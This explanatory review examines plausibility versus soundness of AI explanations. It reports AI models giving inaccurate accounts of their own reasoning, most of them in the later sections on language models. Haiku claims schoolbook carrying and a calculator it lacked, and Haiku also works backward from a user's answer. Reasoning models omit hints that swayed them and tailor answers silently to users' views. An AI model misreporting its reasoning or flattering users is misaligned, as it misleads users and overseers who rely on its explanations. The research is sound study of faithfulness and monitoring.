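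The boundary is less clear when the evidence is what someone says. Hahn points out that people hearing an explanation of something unfamiliar have to judge the source as well as the content. The applicant can reasonably distrust a lender that tells her something she finds improbable, and the 30% in the example already allows for a misleading answer. But she would be counting her belief twice if she used it to conclude that the lender was lying, then treated the supposed lie as further evidence of the ban.

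ECHO can produce a similar kind of double counting. With the default settings, a belief linked only to the evidence node settles at an activation of .44. If we add a hypothesis that the belief would explain, but for which there is no other evidence, the two activate each other and the belief settles at .51. In probability theory, noticing that a belief would explain something nobody has observed does not make the belief more likely. People may make the same mistake, so ECHO may still describe them well here, but a network's settling on an answer does not show that the answer is well supported.

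People can also go wrong by failing to think of alternatives. In a 2016 experiment by Thorstad and Wolff, participants took a lift to a laboratory. Each time the doors began to close, a man at the back moved his hands apart and the doors opened again. A second person, hidden outside, was pressing the button. When asked what had happened, most participants gave explanations suggesting that the man had opened the doors, although he was nowhere near them. They were less convinced when asked what they had finally concluded than when asked what they had felt for a moment. Their general knowledge of lifts counted against their first answer, but it seems to have had its full effect only when they reflected.

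So a researcher can't diagnose confirmation bias just from seeing a user accept a familiar explanation or reject a strange one, because the broker and the applicant did that and both reasoned correctly. A better test would measure users' beliefs first, then give them equally strong evidence for and against those beliefs. Unbiased users would change the odds by the same factor in each direction, while biased users would change them more when the evidence agreed with their beliefs.

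## How agreement with beliefs can hide an unsound explanation

An explanation that agrees with a user's beliefs can still misdescribe the system. In the lending example, the broker's beliefs about the market were accurate, but he would still be misled in about 8% of the cases where the lender cited loans. A user with mistaken beliefs is at greater risk, because the explanation that best fits those beliefs may well be false.

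### When the two properties conflict

An explanation can be both sound and coherent if the system works as the user believes. If she is wrong about some part of the system, a sound explanation must either contradict her on that point or leave it out.

Suppose the lender's model uses both the applicant's loans and her district, but she believes that it ignores addresses. An explanation that cites only the loans is true and fits her belief, but it leaves her false belief uncorrected. A fuller explanation would have to mention the district and contradict her belief.

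In the table, the applicant believes that the lender looks at debts and ignores addresses, and the model refuses her for only one reason.

| | Agrees with her beliefs | Contradicts her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model refused her because of her loans, and the lender cites her loans. | The model refused her because of her district, and the lender cites her district. |
| Unsound | The model refused her because of her district, and the lender cites her loans. | The model refused her because of her loans, and the lender cites her district. |

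The table has four cells, but the applicant can hear only two different explanations. If the lender cites her loans, she will probably believe the explanation, but she can't tell from it whether it is sound. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an explanation like the one in the bottom left cell can deceive users into thinking that a model follows a rationale it does not.

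Agreement with beliefs can hide an unsound explanation even when nobody intends it to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a program that learns from explanations written by people to put a model's decisions into words. Its training rewards it for sounding like those people, and nothing guarantees that its output matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg add that many researchers don't say whether they are measuring plausibility or soundness, and sometimes confuse the two.

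Sokol and Flach remark that users seldom examine the reasoning behind an unsurprising decision, so an unsound explanation is hardest to notice in such cases. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a related finding that explanations had little effect on users' trust when the system's decisions matched their expectations. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist looking at a heat map, an image that highlights the parts of a scan that mattered to a model. The model relies on a spurious correlation, but the radiologist may settle for a plausible reading of the map and miss the problem.

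### Explanations of a biased bail model

The best-known experiment on this danger concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) describe it in *How do I fool you?*. They used court records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

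Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that the students ought to distrust. Its if-then rules used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted most. They also produced three explanations of the model, each a set of rules that closely reproduced its predictions. In the main test, 41 of the students were randomly assigned to see either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

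| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

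Each percentage rests on only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between about 10% and the two higher figures is much harder to attribute to chance. Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the increase in trust, and the students' written reasons support this. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

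Unlike the coherence studies by Zemla's team and by Blom and colleagues, this study established what the students believed before showing them explanations. However, those beliefs were about what a bail model should use, not what this model actually used. Because the explanation didn't mention race, the students apparently inferred that the model ignored it.

The misleading explanations could agree so closely with the model because some features are correlated, as postcode and race can be. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even match a model perfectly and still mislead. In their proof, two features always have the same value, and the model uses the one that users object to while the explanation cites the one they want.

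If everyone in the applicant's district had three loans and nobody elsewhere did, a model that refuses people from the district would make the same decisions as a rule that refuses people with three loans. If the lender cited the rule, the explanation would agree with the model on every applicant. But if she repaid a loan, the model would still refuse her. Designers often measure soundness by comparing outputs in this way, but even a perfect score does not establish that an explanation gives the model's real reason.

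Features do not have to match perfectly for this to work. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a potentially misleading explanation exists for an untrustworthy model whenever:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is how often the best unrestricted explanation, E, disagrees with the model, B. The term ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses the features people want and avoids the ones they object to. The term ε_A is the extra disagreement that comes from explaining this substitute with acceptable features only. The term ε₊ is the most disagreement the user will tolerate. If the first three values are 1%, 2% and 1%, the left side is 6%. A user satisfied with 94% agreement could then receive an explanation that never mentions race, although the model relies on it.

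Lakkaraju and Bastani produced their explanations by adapting a program that searches for short, accurate sets of rules. They removed every rule that mentioned an unwanted feature and rewarded the program for including the features they wanted. This reward is a crude form of coherence. A designer who rewarded explanations for citing the features that users expect would be running a similar search, and could mislead people without meaning to.

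### What users learn from explanations

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 people play an investment game online for real money. In each round, the player saw ten traits of a borrower and chose whether to invest 10 units. The investment doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise.

Participants first judged ten borrowers alone. They then made twenty decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI system that predicted who would repay. Some also saw LIME explanations of how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without help.

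The explanations changed how much weight participants gave the traits. While the AI was helping, participants gave 240% more weight to a borrower's competitiveness and about 95% more to patience, both of which LIME had marked as important. They gave about 45% less weight to agreeableness, which they had relied on most at first. Part of the change lasted into the final stage, when participants worked without the AI. Participants who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

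The researchers had chosen traits about which people had few strong beliefs. The game therefore shows that explanations can change beliefs, but it is less suited to testing whether people accept some explanations more readily than others. In a second study, 153 property experts estimated the listing prices of real German apartments. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people adopted what confirmed their existing beliefs more readily than what contradicted them, a form of confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even build up. These changes in belief also affected people's decisions in related tasks.

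An unsound explanation that fits a user's beliefs could therefore do harm beyond the decision it describes. If the lender wrongly cites her loans, the applicant becomes more confident that it ignores addresses. If a sound explanation next month mentions her district, it would then contradict a stronger belief. Bauer and colleagues did not test this sequence, but it follows if people learn from explanations as selectively as the researchers reported.

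### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined what happens when an AI system contradicts a user's own answer. In a comparison covering 3,544 cases, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. They were better than chance at telling when to switch, but they still often made the wrong choice.

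The form of the explanation made a large difference to people with no AI experience. They switched to a correct answer in 76.7% of cases with a written explanation and 72.6% with a bar chart, compared with 51.1% and 53.0% for experienced users. However, written explanations seemed to be the most convincing form for inexperienced users whether or not the AI was right, so much of the benefit may have come from persuasion.

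Explanations can also make people more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. The explanation did not reliably change their accuracy (49.8% before it, 48.8% after), but their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so most would probably have done better by copying its answers.

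The explanations that people like best may be the least useful for catching mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers from large language models. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, as helpful in only 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations of another kind, even though these had been written separately to support the answer. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

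*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined why people choose one explanation over another, using a quiz that players answered with the help of several AI systems. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, including its length and whether it quoted the question, and tested how well each feature predicted that the answer was correct and that players would choose it. They found a gap between what predicted correct answers and what predicted players' choices, and they advise people to look for signs of real understanding, not just familiar wording. Players' instincts were sometimes right, though. In one case, they switched to a correct answer because an explanation cited the text of the question.

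The participants in these studies could use their own knowledge of the subject, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of soundness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with an artificial task. Its 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each graph was supposed to show what the classification depended on. The researchers had created both the graphs and the classifier, so they could make the highlighting overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the stretch the classifier actually used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more rounds without feedback.

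Participants predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. This was true even though participants had no prior beliefs about the graphs that an explanation could agree with. When designers ask users whether an explanation makes sense, the answers may therefore be least informative when the explanation is wrong.

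Baer and colleagues also review earlier experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations. In one by Morrison and colleagues, such explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had received incorrect explanations of architectural styles also did worse when they later worked alone. This suggests that the harm can continue after people stop using the system, as the results of Bauer and colleagues would predict.

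These studies support different parts of the worry about coherence. Lakkaraju and Bastani varied how well explanations fitted people's beliefs while keeping how closely they matched the model nearly constant. Baer and colleagues varied soundness in a task where people had no relevant beliefs. An experiment that varied both soundness and fit with beliefs would most directly test whether people miss an unsound explanation more often when it fits their beliefs.

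### Scoring agreement with people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a computer to score how well explanations agree with human judgement. Annotators mark the parts of an image or text that they consider good reasons for the correct answer, and a program compares these with the parts that the explanation method highlights. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, write the general form of such a score as:

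P = similarity(E_human, E_AI)

A common measure of similarity between people's annotations and a method's explanation is intersection over union, the number of items marked by both divided by the number marked by either. Suppose annotators mark 8 words in an applicant's letter as reasons to refuse her, and a method highlights 10 words, including 6 of those 8. Together they mark 12 different words, so the score is 6/12, or .5. Another measure, the pointing game, measures how often the point the method ranks as most important falls inside the area people marked.

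Such scores are popular. Jin and colleagues cite the review that listed twelve properties of explanations, which examined 312 papers proposing new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation, 62 (34%) measured plausibility, more than measured any other property. The review calls this property coherence and treats it as separate from correctness, so a good coherence score leaves correctness untested.

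The formula for P contains the human explanation and the machine's explanation but not the model, so replacing the model with a completely different one would not change the score if the explanation stayed the same. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection, noting that the prior knowledge used in these scores is independent of the model.

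A model might detect pneumonia from a stamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A sound explanation method would highlight the stamp and score zero for agreement with doctors, because no doctor would mark it as a sign of disease. A method that highlighted the lungs on every X-ray, whatever the model did, would score well. A researcher who chose between them by score would pick the second and never learn about the stamp. If the model did rely on the lungs, both methods would highlight them and the score would do no harm. The score misleads people when a model has learned something they don't expect, which is when they most need an explanation.

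A low score is ambiguous too. The method may have misdescribed a sensible model, or it may have correctly described a foolish one.

The same overlap calculation can measure soundness if it uses a different reference. Baer and colleagues also used overlap to set the correctness of their explanations, but they compared the highlighting with the stretch of the graph that really determined the classification. They could do this only because they had designed the task. Researchers rarely know what really determines the output of a model trained on real data, and annotators' opinions can't replace that knowledge. This may be why Baer and colleagues discuss such measures as tests of correctness, while *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, associates them with plausibility. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported overlap of .8 without knowing what the researchers compared the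 explanation with.

Overlap scores are also only a rough measure of coherence, because they show how far an explanation agrees with the annotators, whose beliefs may differ from the reader's.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jin and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. In their view, explanations exist partly to reveal a model's errors, biases and shortcuts. They compare an explanation method to a peer reviewer or a political opposition, whose role is to find fault. Choosing or improving methods by how reasonable they make the model look favors explanations that hide these flaws from users who need to see them.

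They illustrate the danger with a model that is right 90% of the time. If more plausible explanations lead doctors to accept its advice in an extra 5% of cases, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the advice is right, a tenth of those extra cases will be errors, which means doctors will accept wrong advice in another 0.5% of all cases.

This example leaves out the other nine-tenths of the extra cases, in which the advice is right. Jin and colleagues deal with these through a theorem about the accuracy of a person and an AI working together. Under their assumptions, this accuracy, t, is:

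t = h + m(1 − h)fᵣ − h(1 − m)f_w

The person's accuracy without the AI is h, and the AI's accuracy is m. The person accepts the AI's advice with probability fᵣ when it is right and f_w when it is wrong, and otherwise relies on her own judgement. Accepting advice helps when the AI is right and she would have been wrong, and it hurts in the opposite case. The formula assumes that she is equally accurate on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

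The table applies the formula to invented figures for a doctor who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| Explanations | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Cases in which she accepts wrong advice | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately convincing | 70% | 70% | 7% | 87% |
| More convincing, right or wrong | 75% | 75% | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| Always convincing | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
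| Convincing mainly when the AI is right | 95% | 30% | 3% | 94.7% |

Making every explanation more convincing improves the doctor's results here because the AI is more accurate than she is. But it can never raise their joint accuracy above the AI's 90%, at which point she is approving whatever it recommends. To do better than either alone, she has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Jin and colleagues therefore allow researchers to measure plausibility as a means to an end, for example to check whether explanations are less convincing when the AI is wrong.

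The theorem applies only if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. In one experiment, participants switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. This suggests that acceptance is somewhat related to correctness, although people may have been using their own knowledge of the question and not the explanation. If explanations are sound, a bad decision will sometimes come with a visibly bad reason. Optimizing explanations for plausibility would weaken this useful connection between plausibility and correctness.

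Jin and colleagues also accept one way of making explanations more plausible, which is to train the model itself to use features people consider sensible. The explanation then agrees with people because the model has changed.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system built to persuade therefore has a different goal from its user, so they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

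Other researchers reply that an explanation can't inform people who don't understand or accept it. *Unifying VXAI* keeps plausibility as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) notes that something obvious to an AI expert may be incomprehensible to a specialist in another field, so explanations have to take account of what users know and expect. *Sensible AI* draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of events look for a good story, which need not be accurate. On this view, designers who ignore plausibility misjudge how real users make sense of explanations.

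*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) takes a middle position and treats plausibility as one of five criteria. One expert interviewed for the paper distinguished between a language model adding false information to an explanation and adding correct information that played no part in the original decision. A lender might truthfully tell the applicant that three loans are a heavy burden on her income, although its model never used that information. She would learn something about her finances but be misled about why she was refused. Another expert warned that the risk grows as explanations move further from the model, because users can no longer trace where the information came from.

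In response to the point about understanding, Jin and colleagues argue that plausible features are enough to make an explanation understandable but are not necessary. They imagine a system that tells bees from flies in photographs. If its explanation only highlights an unexpected part of the insect, it may mean nothing to a user. If the system adds a sentence describing what is visible there, she can follow the reasoning even though she would have looked elsewhere.

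The reply is therefore strongest when plausibility means using words and ideas the user knows. The applicant can easily understand "We no longer lend in your district", even though it contradicts what she believes. An explanation can suit her knowledge without agreeing with her conclusions.

Getting users to accept a sound explanation is a harder problem. The applicant who saw only a 10% chance that the loan limit was the reason still thought it probably wasn't after the lender truthfully told her it was. The sound explanation largely failed to inform her, but telling her what she already believed would have made her more confident in a mistake. This is a reason to test whether users come to believe sound explanations, and to find out why when they don't, rather than to prefer the explanations they accept most easily.

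## When language models explain their own answers

Large language models can easily produce explanations that fit people's beliefs because they learn from text that people wrote, including many explanations of how people add numbers, diagnose illnesses and turn down loans. A model can therefore give the explanation a person expects even if it doesn't describe the model's own computation. LIME tests the model it explains, but a language model asked why it gave an answer may write an explanation without checking how it produced that answer.

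A model can explain its answer afterward, when a user asks, or write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Many researchers treat a chain of thought as a description of how the model works. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes this, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

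### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a simple case in which a model's explanation differs from its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found that the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, because the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to answer 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

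The researchers then asked the model for the sum, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced how it produced the answer in this conversation and found the same two calculations as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

The schoolbook account is coherent with what most people learned as children. It is also internally coherent, and its arithmetic is right. But it is unsound, because the trace shows no carrying and no separate sum of the tens digits. The two methods share only a memorised fact about 6 and 9. Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal the problem, since both methods give 95.

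The difference would matter if the model made a mistake. Suppose, to simplify, that the approximate calculation had produced 88 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the model would answer 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets the same answer. A user who believed the schoolbook account would therefore blame a forgotten carry, when the error actually came from a poor estimate.

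Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed the ability to add through a separate process during training, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. The wrong explanation is therefore not evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Limits of the trace

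In the tracing method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, researchers build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component stands in for some of the original model's parts and approximates what they do. The trace describes this replacement, so it only suggests what the original may be doing. To check, the researchers suppress or swap parts of the computation in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted.

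One such check involved the memorised fact about 6 and 9, which the model also uses to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the fact with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses such facts.

Other parts of the computation remain hidden. The replacement never matches the original perfectly, and the method doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The model could have done some carrying in a part they couldn't see. Even if it did, its explanation left out the approximate calculation that the researchers found.

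The method can also confirm an explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning for the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it did compute the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. A reader may not be able to tell from the written reasoning alone whether it is sound.

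### Planting a hint

Tracing is slow and requires access to the model's internals, while hint experiments need only its answers and written reasoning. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning. In some prompts, the feature was an answer attributed to an expert. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as models rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

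In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results of their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

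Young then tested 12 open-weight models. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to each, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young classified the reasoning in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether it depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what a professor believes, and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

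| Model (Young, 2026) | Acknowledged the hint, phrase search and three judges | Acknowledged the hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
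| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge hints, and the number of parameters they use explains little of the difference. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. When the hint was that a Stanford professor believed an answer, the phrase search and its judges counted 97.3% of the reasoning as acknowledging it, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The models probably often mentioned the professor without admitting that their answer depended on him. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged a hint least often (35.5%) when told that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

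Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a final answer is usually short and omits most of the reasoning.

### Newer models and the choice of judge

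Anthropic said in its reports on its models from May to October 2025 that tests like these had become less informative, because recent models rarely used the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this claim in 2026 with 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some incorrect hints (*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*). The newer Claude models did so less than the older ones that Chen and colleagues had tested. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates but rarely mentioned the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often.

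However, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning for the GPT models, the Gemini models and the newest Claude models. A summary might leave out a hint that appears in the full text. This makes the comparison with older models uncertain, though it matters less to a user who also sees only the summary.

Redwood also failed to reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. Its version of the model followed incorrect hints much less often, and its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found hints mentioned in the reasoning far more often than Chen and colleagues had. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same reasoning, the result came close to their 39%. Young's figure for this model was 74.8%, and he suspects that his more explicit hints explain part of the gap. The 25% and 39% are therefore poor guides to how often models in general leave out a hint. The finding that models often leave hints out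 is more secure, since it holds across all three studies.

All 30 models in Redwood's study acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from models solving a problem on a second attempt without needing the hint. The gap fell to 19 points when Redwood excluded questions that the models sometimes got right on their own.

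### What an omission shows

If a model switches to the hinted answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has probably left out something that changed the answer. This isn't certain, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. When Redwood repeated questions that the models had got wrong, again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These changes mainly affect tests with correct hints, since a model is much less likely to arrive at one particular wrong answer by chance.

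A model that omits a cue from its explanation isn't necessarily hiding anything. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. If a model often leaves out cues that had no effect, researchers can't infer much from an omission about whether a cue mattered, so they look at whether the cue changed the answer.

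An omission also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was useless. If changing the reasoning changes the answer, the model was using that reasoning, even if it left something out. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting short the reasoning of Claude models or adding mistakes to it. Young reports that the effect on the models' answers varied substantially from task to task.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that hint experiments make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes a test with harder clues, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model would struggle to work that out without writing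 down some steps. The questions were maths problems that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

METR ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. OpenAI's o3 then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. To get enough runs, METR had to use an unusual prompt that pushed the models to rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

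This helps an investigator, but METR's standard is looser than soundness. In one of METR's invented examples, a model writes that it saw the calculation in a dream, then carries out the steps that the clue requires. METR counts this as faithful in its relaxed sense because all the steps are there. An investigator could work out what had happened, but a customer who believed the explanation would be wrong about where the answer came from.

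The reply also applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and models can do quite a lot without it. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably keep track of data over five or six steps with no written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text in place of reasoning. This raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The improvement must have come from computation that left no trace in the text. Refusing an applicant because of her district takes only one step, so METR's result gives little assurance that a lender's model would mention the district.

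### Reasons that suit the user's opinion

A user's opinion can change both a model's answer and the reasons it gives, or only the reasons. Suppose a language model rejects two loan applicants because each already has three loans. The first has told it that lenders worry about debt, and the second that lenders avoid her district. If the model cites the loans to the first applicant and the district to the second, their opinions haven't changed its decisions, but the second applicant has received a false explanation that fits her beliefs.

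Most research concerns models that change their answers to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said that he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from his answer, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written steps looked like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

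*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) suggests that an opinion enters the model's processing several layers before the model retrieves an answer, then biases what it retrieves. The opinion would therefore affect which answer the model finds, not just how the model words it.

The reasoning that accompanies these answers is often hard to fault. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 101 incorrect responses in which R1-Distill-Llama-8B agreed with a user, and identified 1,462 sentences that moved the model towards the user's answer. About 41% of these sentences offered plausible but incorrect reasoning, and another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a constraint instead of something to test. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), the reasoning of three models on questions with objective answers most often supported another answer, or none,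 before switching abruptly to the user's. A careful reader could notice that switch, but the study also found arguments that left out the other side, which are much harder to spot.

Some of this apparent flattery may come from a general tendency to rely on whatever the prompt contains, rather than from a specific tendency to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also adopt claims that the prompt attributes to someone else. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they sided with the source more often than with the user.

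Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked whether models admit to tailoring their answers. They gave 15 models questions on matters such as a local vote about resettling refugees, together with evidence of the user's outlook. Sometimes the user's message contained a plain summary of the user's views. In other cases, the model had to infer them from emails or browsing history, or received the material through a software tool. They measured silent tailoring as:

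UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning states a decision to tailor the response. UAR is the share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement in the reasoning. If 50% of answers follow the preference and 60% of those include the statement, UAR is 20%.

Across all 15 models and each way of giving the evidence, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. Every model admitted tailoring less often when it had to infer the user's views, and also when the evidence came through a tool. For Qwen 3.5-27B, silent tailoring was 21 percentage points more common when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Instructing models to say how each source had shaped their answer narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four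 of the seven, including all three sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

Each question had two sides, so some answers could have matched the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but the rates may still overstate silent tailoring. The results matter most for assistants that read a user's email or files, because these assistants can learn what the user believes without being told.

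None of these experiments kept the answer fixed to see whether the reasons alone would change, but some of the categories researchers use would apply to such cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts leaving out uncomfortable concerns and matching the user's level of certainty as forms of sycophancy, and a model could do either without changing its conclusion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) judges a model's reasoning about images separately from its final answer. One warning sign is that the model describes the image to suit the user's mistaken belief, which could happen even if its final answer is right.

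A direct test would be to give a model the same question from users with different opinions, keep the pairs where its answer stayed the same, and compare the reasons it gave. Even if the reasons differed, each might cite a real cause of the answer, so researchers would also need to know what caused it.

### Models that report their own weights

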